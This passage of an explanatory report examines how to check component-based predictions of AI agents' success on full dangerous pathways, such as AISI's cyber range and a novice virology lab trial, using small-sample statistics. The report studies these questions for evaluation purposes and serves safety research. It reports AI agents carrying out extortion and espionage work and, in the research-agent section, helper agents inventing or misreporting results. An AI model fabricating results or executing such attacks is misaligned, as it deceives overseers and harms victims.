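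The best-documented full runs by an AI system are on "The Last Ones", AISI's corporate network range, which has 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Each had up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so its success rate could be higher with a larger one. The rate also varies by checkpoint. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later.

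Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs and completed all 32 in three of them, so its other seven runs must have averaged about 18, only a little more than Opus 4.6's average. That would fit a difficult stretch in the second half of the range that Mythos Preview sometimes got through. Confirming this would require the results of each run, which AISI's post doesn't give.

The same post reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at isolated expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. AISI gave the model five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The post publishes no prediction of range performance based on these tasks.

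The 73 per cent expert-level score would be a poor basis for predicting success on the full range. If the model's success rate were 73 per cent on each of the 32 steps, the product rule would give one success in about 24,000 runs. To succeed in 3 runs out of 10, a model needs an average rate of about 96 per cent per step. The most likely explanation for the difference is that most steps on the range are much easier than an expert-level challenge, and the agent can also retry a step that fails. The expert-level score is an average over tasks that AISI did not choose to match the steps of this network, so they are not a component battery for it.

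To turn the range into a validation run, AISI would need a component task for each step or group of steps, with the same tools and a comparable budget. It could build prepared states from its own recorded runs, as Højmark and colleagues did with their successful transcripts. It would then publish the prediction before running the whole range. Its existing runs provide the observed success rate, which usually takes the most resources to obtain.

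### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, a full run usually requires a person, because a language model can't do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

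The main outcome was success at all three tasks in the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five with the internet only (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The difference is well within the range of chance.

Hong and colleagues made a prediction beforehand to decide how many participants they needed. They assumed a success rate for each task and combined the rates in a simulation, with a moderate correlation between growing cells and producing the virus. This is a rare published example of a component-based prediction that can be compared with a result, although the component rates were assumptions, not test results. The table compares the prediction with the result. The observed rates for DNA assembly and virus production are calculated from the differences and ratios that the researchers published.

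| Success rate (per cent) | Internet only, assumed | Internet only, observed | With language models, assumed | With language models, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53 | 55.3 | 58 | 68.8 |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5 | 18.4 | 85.5 | 15.6 |
| Producing the virus | 42 | 11.8 | 63 | 18.2 |
| All three | 18.8 | 6.6 | 40.4 | 5.2 |

The prediction was almost three times too high for the internet group and almost eight times too high for the group with language models. Most of the error came from the assumed rates for the last two tasks. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent, which was closer but still too high. They also expected language models to more than double the success rate.

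With the observed task rates, the product rule would have erred in the other direction, predicting 1.2 per cent for the internet group and 2.0 per cent for the other, well below the actual results. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so those two results were not independent, and people who did well at one task were probably more likely to do well at the others. There were only nine successes in total, so the size of the gap between the predicted and actual results is very uncertain.

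The trial also shows why milestones are useful. Few participants finished any of the harder tasks, so the researchers broke four of the five tasks into smaller steps. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people succeeded in the language model group than in the other group. The exception was completing DNA assembly. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because they did it after seeing the results. The model estimated that language models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a slightly lower success rate and one more than twice as high.

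The trial by Hong and colleagues was closer to a battery of component tests with human participants than to a full-pathway run. They say that participants never joined the tasks into an end-to-end workflow. The organisers provided the DNA for producing the virus, so no participant depended on DNA they had assembled themselves. The 5.2 and 6.6 per cent are the shares of people who passed three separate tests, and any failures in joining the tasks would lower those shares further.

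### Component scores from the same generation of models

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of digital biology tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The novices could use several language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which were also available in the laboratory trial. With language models, their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, since 17 per cent is about three and a half times 5 per cent.

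On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical virology problems, novices with language models scored 0.277, compared with 0.051 for novices without them and 0.222 for experts. Hong and colleagues had chosen their models partly for their scores on this test. The estimated benefit in the laboratory was smaller than these results might suggest. The estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.42, and even the upper end of its interval was below the improvement on the digital tasks. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in their participants, tasks and measures.

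The studies suggest some reasons for the gap. Questions about laboratory work test whether someone knows what to do, but not whether they can do it. Participants in both groups of the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The researchers' assumption was furthest off for the DNA assembly task, in which the language models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials.

A model's test score can also overstate how much a novice will gain from it. On Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology test, models working alone scored 0.492 and novices who used them scored 0.253. On a long virology design task, which resembled a pathway more closely than the multiple-choice tests did, novices did no better with language models (0.534) than without them (0.582). Zhang and colleagues think this was because they had given every participant the key research paper and had also accidentally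 left out part of the instructions.

Neither study provides a component-based prediction for the trial. Converting a score on written questions into the probability that a novice will complete a laboratory step would require a method such as collecting expert estimates, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks.

### How far a full run is ground truth

Ground truth is the correct answer to judge a prediction against. How close a full run comes to ground truth depends on what the evaluators left out, replaced or simplified.

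The main omission from cybersecurity evaluations is active defenders. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), retested a set of capture-the-flag challenges. In an earlier study, almost all human participants had failed the harder ones, even with eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars in total. The researchers conclude that evaluations now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They note that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

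Even weak defences could change the result of a long pathway. If each of the 32 steps on AISI's range carried a 3 per cent chance that a defender would notice and stop the attack, only 38 per cent of otherwise successful runs would escape detection, and a success rate of 30 per cent would fall to about 11 per cent. This calculation assumes the model would behave the same way with defenders present, but an agent that knew about them might work more carefully and use more tokens. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, though a success rate on such a range would apply only to those particular defences.

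In biology, evaluators have to replace steps for safety. Hong and colleagues kept the tasks biologically separate so that nobody went through a continuous process that could produce something dangerous. They also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether a novice could obtain either. The safety measures therefore removed some of the hand-offs that a validation run should test. Future studies could use a harmless process with the same kinds of hand-offs, but evaluators would need evidence that success at it predicts success at the dangerous one.

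To get such evidence, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers describe tasks along a common set of dimensions, measure how similar they are, and check whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on other, similar ones. Their example of a minimum standard is that the proxy task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on new tasks. That is a low standard, since it could leave almost three quarters unexplained. Predicting performance on a dangerous task from a safe one would still be an extrapolation.

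If a person is part of the system, the full run measures the person as well as the model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions, so that an evaluator can tell whether a success came from the model, the person or the combination: people working alone with ordinary tools, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. Zhang and colleagues' study had all three conditions for most of its tasks, while the laboratory trial had no condition with the AI system alone. In the RAND results, people with chatbots failed at challenges that an agent later solved with little human help, but the models had also improved in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the person. Evaluators should not apply a correction from a trial with novices to an autonomous agent, or the other way round.

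Human trials can take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues also propose fitting a regression to earlier trials and using it to forecast, from a new model's benchmark scores, how much the model would help people. Researchers would then run new trials only as spot checks or when the forecast exceeded a set limit. This is close to the calibration proposal, except that it predicts uplift to a human user instead of an AI agent's success rate. Vaccaro and colleagues present it only as a first step.

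### Recorded incidents as a check

Real attacks are an appealing check on risk models because they have real defenders and no replaced steps. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks that analysts update with new evidence, which could include recorded incidents. The paper describes two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

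Incidents like these can reveal gaps in a risk model. If investigators can reconstruct an attack step by step, evaluators can check whether their pathway includes every step, whether the attacker took a different route, and where a person had to take over from the AI system. An incident can also disprove a claim that current systems can't carry out a certain kind of attack.

Incidents are much less useful for checking a success rate, since nobody knows how many similar attempts failed. A model that predicts one success in a thousand attempts is compatible with 17 victims if the attackers tried 17,000 targets. Investigators also learn only about the attacks that somebody noticed, which may have been clumsier than the rest. Analysts could compare recorded losses with the yearly losses estimated by risk models such as Murray and colleagues', but a mismatch could come from a wrong estimate of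 the number of attackers as easily as from wrong step probabilities.

The absence of incidents is even harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports an argument from sceptics that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its release. This counts against predictions that a model with those scores would quickly cause a disaster. It is weak evidence about what the model can do, because a catastrophe also requires a capable attacker who wants to cause one, a way around any safeguards on the model, a vulnerable target and enough time.

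## Comparing the prediction with a small number of runs

A full-pathway evaluation often produces only about ten results. With so few, the observed success rate can be far from the true one by chance, so an evaluator needs a way to tell a wrong prediction from chance variation. The five-step theft, with its predicted success rate of 0.36, shows how well ten runs can test a prediction.

### What ten runs can rule out

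If the predicted success probability of 0.36 is right and the ten runs are independent, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. Three and four successes are the most likely results, with a combined probability of about one half. The probability of at most one success is between 7 and 8 per cent, and the probability of none is about 1 per cent. By the usual convention, a result counts against a prediction if the prediction gives less than a 5 per cent chance of a result at least that extreme. An evaluator who suspects that 0.36 is too high can therefore reject it only if all ten runs fail.

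A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are compatible with a result. These are exact binomial intervals at 95 per cent confidence:

| Successes in ten runs | Compatible true success rates (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 31 |
| 1 | 0.3 to 45 |
| 3 | 7 to 65 |
| 6 | 26 to 88 |
| 8 | 44 to 97 |

The predicted 36 per cent lies inside the interval for any result from one to seven successes in ten runs. If all ten runs fail, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on the true success rate is 26 per cent. That is below the prediction, but a model that completes a network theft one time in four would still be dangerous.

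The common textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) to treat the observed success rate as normally distributed, which can give the wrong answer with so few runs. For one success in ten, its upper limit is 29 per cent instead of the exact 45 per cent, which makes the prediction appear wrong. For no successes, the interval has zero width. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, has the same defect, because samples drawn from ten failures contain only failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against both methods and recommends Bayesian intervals or more suitable frequentist ones.

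Evaluators can also measure how strongly a result favours one success rate over another. One success in ten runs is 4.7 times as likely at a true rate of 0.18 as at 0.36. Zero successes is 12 times as likely at 0.18, while three successes slightly favour 0.36. These ratios are useful when a result is suggestive but misses the conventional 5 per cent threshold, as one success does.

### How many runs a test needs

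The power of a test is its probability of detecting an error of a given size. Suppose the true success rate is 0.18, half of the prediction. With a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, an evaluator with ten runs would detect the error only if all ten failed, which would happen 14 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take roughly 40 runs. The table shows the power for three possible true rates.

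| Runs | Reject 0.36 if successes are at most | Power if the true rate is 0.27 | Power if the true rate is 0.18 | Power if the true rate is 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4% | 14% | 39% |
| 20 | 3 | 17% | 50% | 90% |
| 40 | 9 | 33% | 83% | over 99% |

Detecting a true rate of 0.27 with 80 per cent power would take about 170 runs. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, even 40 runs could use 4 billion tokens. A small validation exercise can therefore detect a prediction that is several times too high, but will usually miss one that is a third too high.

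*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that ends data collection once a Bayesian interval is as narrow as the user requested. Such a rule would seldom stop a validation exercise early, because estimating a rate near 0.36 to within ten percentage points either way takes about 90 runs. Evaluators should fix any stopping rule in advance. If they keep adding runs until the result disagrees with the prediction, they will find disagreements that are due only to chance.

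These calculations treat 0.36 as exact, but the prediction is uncertain because it rests on ten component attempts per step. If we put a uniform prior on each step's success rate and average over the resulting distribution of predictions, the probability that ten full runs all fail is about 8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a fixed prediction of 0.36. Ten failures would then not be enough to reject the prediction. More component attempts would narrow the distribution.

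Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give a formula that covers the error from both kinds of test. They define the horizon residual as the natural logarithm of the prediction divided by the observed success rate. A positive residual means that the full runs fell short of the prediction. Dividing the other way round, observed rate by prediction, gives the integration factor. If the rate qᵢ for step i comes from mᵢ attempts, and the full-run success rate P comes from m₀ runs, the variance of the residual is approximately

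Σ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P)/(m₀P)

For the theft, with ten attempts per step and ten full runs, the variance of the log ratio of prediction to result is 0.115 + 0.178 = 0.293, so the standard error is 0.54. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio therefore extends by a factor of about 2.9 in each direction. With 100 attempts per step the factor is still 2.3, because most of the error comes from the full runs.

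Peng and colleagues recommend the formula only for planning. It assumes that the estimates are independent, and the variance grows without limit as any success rate approaches zero. If every full run fails, the residual is undefined, so evaluators have to decide beforehand how to report zeros.

A few full runs can refute a very low prediction, but they cannot confirm it. Phuong and colleagues' upper bound for "Implement paper" was below 1 in 2,700. At that rate, the chance of even one success in ten full runs would be less than 0.4 per cent. Ten failures would fit the bound, but they would also occur about 60 per cent of the time if the true rate were 5 per cent.

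The forty failed component attempts behind that bound are also weaker evidence if the same cause can make several steps succeed. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Bishop and Povyakalo on system reliability, which allows for any dependence between components. Without an assumption that limits this dependence, the bound from forty failed component attempts is no lower than the bound from forty failed full runs, about 9 per cent.

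### What milestone records add

Ten full runs of the theft produce about 36 step results if the component rates hold and each run ends at its first failure. In that case, all ten runs attempt step one, about nine reach step two, seven reach step three, five reach step four, and four or five reach step five.

Recording which steps each run passes doesn't by itself make the estimate of the overall success rate more precise. Suppose that nine of ten runs pass step one, seven pass step two, five pass step three, four pass step four and three finish. The product of the step rates is 9/10 × 7/9 × 5/7 × 4/5 × 3/4, which cancels to 3/10. This estimate is exactly as uncertain as one based only on three successes in ten runs.

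The records are more useful for locating a mismatch. Peng and colleagues split the horizon residual into one term per step, the logarithm of the ratio between the component rate and the rate in full runs that reached the step. In this example, the residual is 0.19, and step four contributes 0.12 of it. But the component rate of 0.9 predicts 4.5 passes in five tries at step four, and the runs produced four, so the apparent weakness there is a difference of only half a run. A shortfall that first appears at step four can also come from a problem that began at step two.

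Larger gaps can be inconclusive too. In the earlier example, the model passed step four in nine of ten component tests and four of eight full runs. If there were no real difference, the chance of a gap at least that large in that direction would be 9 per cent by Fisher's exact test, a method for comparing small samples. An evaluator who applies a 5 per cent test to each of five steps has up to a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent.

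Steps within a run are not independent, because an early mistake or lucky discovery can affect everything that follows. An evaluator who counts 36 step results as 36 separate experiments will therefore report intervals that are too narrow. Only some runs reach the late steps, and in those runs the agent may have mapped the network unusually well, so their success rate at step five may be higher than a typical run's would be.

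*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang et al., 2026) reports separately how often runs reach the point where an ability is needed and how often those runs then succeed. In one of its security tasks, the agent has to find a value and use it many steps later. From final scores alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing the value. The checkpoints showed that many runs failed before the model had seen the value, and that it usually finished the task once it had.

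Shao and colleagues then gave the model a hint about finding the value and compared its effect with that of an equally long but uninformative message. The hint raised the share of runs that found the value from 65.5 to 95.4 per cent, but it lowered the share for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. They also record crashes of the test system separately from failures of the agent. With only ten runs, misclassifying one crash changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

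### Hierarchical models

Evaluation data are nested, with steps inside runs, runs inside a pathway, and pathways inside a broader kind of threat. A hierarchical model estimates the variation at all these levels at once. If a step or pathway has little data, the model pulls the estimate for it towards the average of its group.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show why the levels matter. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent N times on each of M tasks drawn from a larger population. The variance of the average success rate is

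(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M

where ρ is the agent's true success rate on a task and τ² is the variance of ρ across tasks. More runs per task shrink the second term but leave τ² unchanged. If success rates across network thefts averaged 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 runs on one network would estimate the average with a standard error of about 0.2. Ten runs on each of ten networks would reduce it to about 0.08. Repeating one range many times therefore checks the prediction for that range, but says little about its accuracy on other networks.

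AISI's *HiBayES* is a Bayesian software package for fitting such models to small, nested evaluations. AISI tested it on agent tasks that AI models solved either every time or never. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, uses related models to separate sources of variation and estimate the difficulty of each test item.

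For the theft, an evaluator could start from the component test's log-odds of passing each step (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and add two adjustments. One, the same for every step, would measure how far the full runs fall short of the component prediction. The other would allow for runs that go badly throughout. The evaluator could then estimate the common adjustment from all 36 or so step results instead of ten final outcomes. This gain depends on the shortfall being similar at every step. If one hand-off caused all of it, this method would wrongly spread it over the others.

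Hierarchical methods also need enough units at each level. Peng and colleagues recommend a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks, but a validation exercise on a single pathway has only one task to resample. With two ranges, a Bayesian estimate of the variation between ranges would depend mostly on the prior. AISI resamples both tasks and runs to get intervals for its large set of narrow tasks, but its graph of range results shades the area between the worst and best run. The shaded area shows how much the runs varied, but it is not a confidence interval and cannot narrow as evaluators add runs.

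### A direct test of the milestone method

The most direct published comparison of component-based predictions with full runs is the 2024 experiment by Højmark and colleagues. They used ten harmless tasks, including debugging a program, solving a chain of puzzles hidden in folders and analysing a file of food sales. They say the tasks come mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, but they label only four as adapted from it. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo the other four.

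For each task, the researchers made 100 full runs and 100 attempts at each milestone. The agent received the same prompt in both conditions, with instructions to submit its answer at each milestone. The researchers then graded the full runs in two ways. Under ordered grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted every milestone correctly and in order. Under final-answer grading, only the last answer counted.

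The table gives all results as percentages. The upper bound is the 97.5th percentile of the distribution for the milestone estimate.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Upper bound | Full runs, ordered | Full runs, final answer | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a script | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Debug a program | 2 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 30 | 40 | 5.0 |
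| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6 | 23.2 | 20 | 25 | 0.0 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6 | 75.3 | 72 | 76 | 13.8 |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 31.7 | 39.8 | 38 | 48 | 1.7 |
| Scavenger hunt in folders | 5 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 46 | 79 | 0.4 |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 73 | 95 | 5.5 |
| Fibonacci numbers | 3 | 24.8 | 32.8 | 27 | 29 | 1.7 |
| Freon volumes | 2 | 55.6 | 64.9 | 58 | 91 | 0.2 |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96 | 96 | 0.4 |

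Under ordered grading, only one of the ten full-run rates fell outside the interval for the milestone estimate. It was the rate for the script task, where one run in 100 succeeded but the interval's upper bound was 0.3 per cent. Even this mismatch may be chance, since a true rate of 0.3 per cent would produce at least one success in 100 runs about a quarter of the time.

Under final-answer grading, all ten rates were above their milestone estimates, and seven fell outside the interval. Two of those seven, marathon pace and the Collatz sequence, exceeded the upper bound by less than two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 runs. The gaps were clearest in the scavenger hunt, where the true rate was about twice the estimate, and the freon task, where the rate was 91 per cent and the estimate was 55.6. The estimate did not count runs that reached the right answer by another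 route.

Expert best-of-N underestimated the full-run rate on every task under both kinds of grading. On repeated doubling, the agent succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but the estimate was 0.4 per cent. The researchers used only three expert-guided runs per task and left out any that failed, which should have raised the estimates.

The experiment favoured the milestone method because Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks and built the prepared states from the agent's own transcripts. Their good result under ordered grading therefore gives little evidence about whether the transport assumption holds when evaluators write the prepared states themselves. The tasks were also short, with a limit of 30 messages per run, and the models are now old.

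### Later comparisons

Højmark and colleagues suggested that evaluators borrow other methods for estimating rare events, including weighted ensemble sampling, which uses more compute on partial attempts that look likely to succeed. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies this method to single responses from a model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts another method, multilevel splitting, to a model's internal activations. Neither method estimates an agent's success on a long task. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at an early stage.

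*Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) reports the kind of comparison that the calibration proposal needs, for a robot that had to walk through a door and then to an object. Multiplying the robot's success rates on the two separate tasks gives a prediction of 89 per cent, but it completed both in sequence only 71 per cent of the time. It sometimes came through the door facing away from the object. This prediction was too high, whereas the predictions were too low in the work of Højmark and colleagues and for GPT-5.5 on *APIFlow-Bench*. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that component-based predictions always err in the same direction.

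Software benchmarks have also compared separate steps with continuous work. According to Peng and colleagues, agents in SWE-Milestone score about 80 per cent or higher when each milestone starts from a clean copy of the code, but at most 38 per cent when they work continuously. In ChainSWE, agents fix 58.9 per cent of bugs when they start from correct fixes to the earlier bugs, and 36.5 per cent when they build on their own earlier changes. Neither benchmark combines the separate scores into a prediction for the whole task.

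Peng and colleagues propose fixing the prediction before comparing it with a small number of full runs. They list nine earlier studies, each of which contains only part of this procedure. They argue for the method but report no new experiments. They also recommend repeating the calculation with several reasonable ways of dividing the task into steps, and claiming a mismatch only if its direction is the same each time.

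### One model's success rate and the order of several models

A method that always predicted half the true success rate would still rank models correctly. A developer could use that ranking to choose which of several model checkpoints should go through a full-pathway evaluation, but it would need accurate rates to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

The 2024 experiment suggests that the milestone method may be better at ranking than at estimating rates. Ranking the ten tasks by milestone estimate gives nearly the same order as ranking them by final-answer success, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. For expert best-of-N, the correlation is below 0.1. But this is a ranking of tasks attempted by two different models, and it does not show that the method would rank several models correctly on one task.

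Testing a predicted ranking of models requires full runs of each model, and small samples often fail to rank them correctly. If two models have true success rates of 0.2 and 0.4, ten runs of each will put the stronger model ahead about 78 per cent of the time, tie them 12 per cent of the time, and put the weaker model ahead 10 per cent of the time.

The published cyber results come from too few runs to show reliably whether component tasks rank models correctly. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks but completed the full-pathway test "The Last Ones" in two of ten runs, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. This is weak evidence that the component tasks ranked the models wrongly, because two models with the same true success rate of 25 per cent would differ by at least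 one success about 80 per cent of the time. AISI later reported three successes in ten for GPT-5.5, against six for the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. If both had a true success rate of 45 per cent, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would occur about 26 per cent of the time.

The component scores for these models are also too close to the maximum to rank them reliably. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of the six. A ranking test needs component tasks that at least some of the models fail, and models whose full-pathway success rates are far apart. Four such models would be a reasonable start, since an uninformative battery has only a 1 in 24 chance of ordering four models correctly. Ranking widely separated models correctly would still not show that the battery can distinguish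 successive checkpoints of the same model.

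## Why predictions and full runs disagree

When full runs differ from a prediction by more than chance or unequal token budgets can explain, the evaluator should find the cause before changing the prediction, because some causes will also affect later models and others may not. If the battery left out a step, the prediction will probably be too high for the next model as well. But if the tested model kept losing its notes halfway through a run, a model with a better memory may not have the problem.

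### Full runs that fall short

A battery can fail to test a step because every component task has already done it for the model. For example, component tasks normally name the target, so they don't test whether the model can find the weak point. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this kind of help in *RangeFactory*. They built 1,148 simulated networks, each with three vulnerable machines that an agent had to take over in order, and ran four models on them with different amounts of information. Kimi-K3, the best of the four, completed 55.7 per cent of the networks when it knew the layout, the vulnerable services, the published flaw in each one and any credentials it needed, but only 15.4 per cent when it knew just the entry address and the objective. The success rates of the other three models fell by factors of 3.8 to 5.2.

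The network layout alone raised Kimi-K3's rate only to 20.1 per cent, so most of the benefit came from details of the weaknesses. An evaluator whose component tasks name the target and its flaw could therefore overestimate, by several times, the success rate of an attacker who has to find them. Part of the gap may be due to memory, since the name of a published flaw can help a model recall training data about it.

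Component environments also contain fewer distractions than real networks. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50, without changing the vulnerable ones, Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 60.8 to 50.2 per cent and its median number of tool calls rose by 70 per cent. The other three models' success rates also fell by about ten points, although the researchers' very conservative intervals for these drops include zero.

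A prediction can be too high even when the list of steps is complete, if the steps don't fit together. In the five-step theft, step two is to take control of a machine. If the component task counts reading files as control, but step three requires running commands, an agent can pass step two and still be unable to start step three. Jiang and colleagues tested this with vulnerabilities that an agent had already exploited one at a time. They joined the vulnerabilities into chains of three and gave another agent a working procedure for each vulnerability. When they chose the vulnerabilities at random, the agent completed 4 per cent of the chains. When they chose them so that each step provided what the next one needed, it completed 43.5 per cent. Also checking known practical conditions, such as whether an exploit would work from its new position in the network, raised this to 60 per cent.

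The remaining failures came from both the agent and the chains. Of 200 chains that met all these conditions, 190 passed the checks on the environment, and the agent completed 89 of those at the first attempt. A diagnostic agent attributed 77 failures to the attacking agent's execution and found 24 conflicts between steps, a total equal to the 101 chains left uncompleted. But an agent that has exploited a flaw once might not manage it every time. If each exploit worked in 78 per cent of attempts on its own, about 47 per cent of three-step chains would succeed at the first attempt, the same share as here, even if joining the steps caused no extra failures.

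A full run also requires the model to keep and use the access it gains. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes machines that restart periodically, so an agent loses its access if it has not prepared a way back in. A component test that ends as soon as the agent takes control would not reveal this problem. In another of the paper's networks, the agents took over a company's internal wiki but did not search it systematically for the passwords that would have opened the next system. No agent in the main evaluation solved that task, nor did an agent designed for penetration testing. A component test would have counted the takeover as a success, although the takeover was valuable to the attacker mainly for the information in the wiki.

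Agents also have to work from their own flawed output. Suppose the component task for step three of the theft accepts any map that shows most of the network, and one in three accepted maps omits the machine that holds the records. The model passes step four 90 per cent of the time with a complete map and 30 per cent of the time without one. Its average at step four is then 70 per cent, and the success rate for the whole theft falls from 36 to 28 per cent. The component tests would miss this drop because they start step four with a complete map prepared by the evaluator.

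Planning and error recovery are harder to test because the work is spread over the whole pathway. Irregular describes failures such as wrong choices between branches, dead ends that grow out of small errors, and actions that no longer match the system's real state. A battery could include a task for each, but the evaluator would have to create the bad situation, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to notice than planted ones.

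### Two research projects

AI research is a good example of an area where planning goes untested. Many developers test whether their models could do this research on their own, but most of the tests ask the model to improve a score that a program can check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs for its experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

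The agents did all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. In a survey taken before respondents knew the results, 9 of 11 expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

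The agents made poor decisions about the research itself. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, discarded them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that the method it was looking for did not exist. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected both agents' drafts, often for reasons the human reviewers later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

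These agents would probably have scored well on a set of tasks in literature search, coding, running experiments and writing, but those tasks would not have measured their ability to recognize a failed approach in time to try another. Kirgis and colleagues did not calculate a component-based prediction, so their study shows the direction of the error but not its size. The agents did recover from some mistakes. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

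Poor elicitation could be part of the explanation. The agent software crashed repeatedly, and the researchers had to reset the session 14 times in one project and 5 times in the other, losing context each time. Both projects produced poor papers despite this difference. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software. The newer model used better data but spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving little to test the one it chose. Again, the experiments were too small and the paper contributed nothing new.

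Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions and may have preferred their own methods. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias. In an earlier experiment, the group had a similar agent build and release a phone app on its own. That result suggests that agents can sometimes complete long projects, and that the difficulty here was the open-ended research.

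### Full runs that do better than predicted

A component-based prediction usually describes one route, but an agent can succeed by any route. Suppose that, in 30 per cent of the runs that pass step two of the theft, the agent finds a backup copy of the records on the first machine it controls. Those runs then need only step five. The success rate for the theft rises from 36 to 43 per cent, although none of the component rates has changed.

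In Liu and colleagues' tests on real web applications, the choice of score changes how dangerous GPT-5.5 looks. The model exploited 16.1 per cent of the 110 known vulnerabilities in an average attempt. Over three attempts it found 31 different ones, or 28 per cent, spread over 12 of the 15 applications. For an attacker who needs only one way into an application, 12 out of 15 is the more relevant figure. It overstates the danger, because some of the vulnerabilities would not give an attacker control of a machine, but 16.1 per cent understates it.

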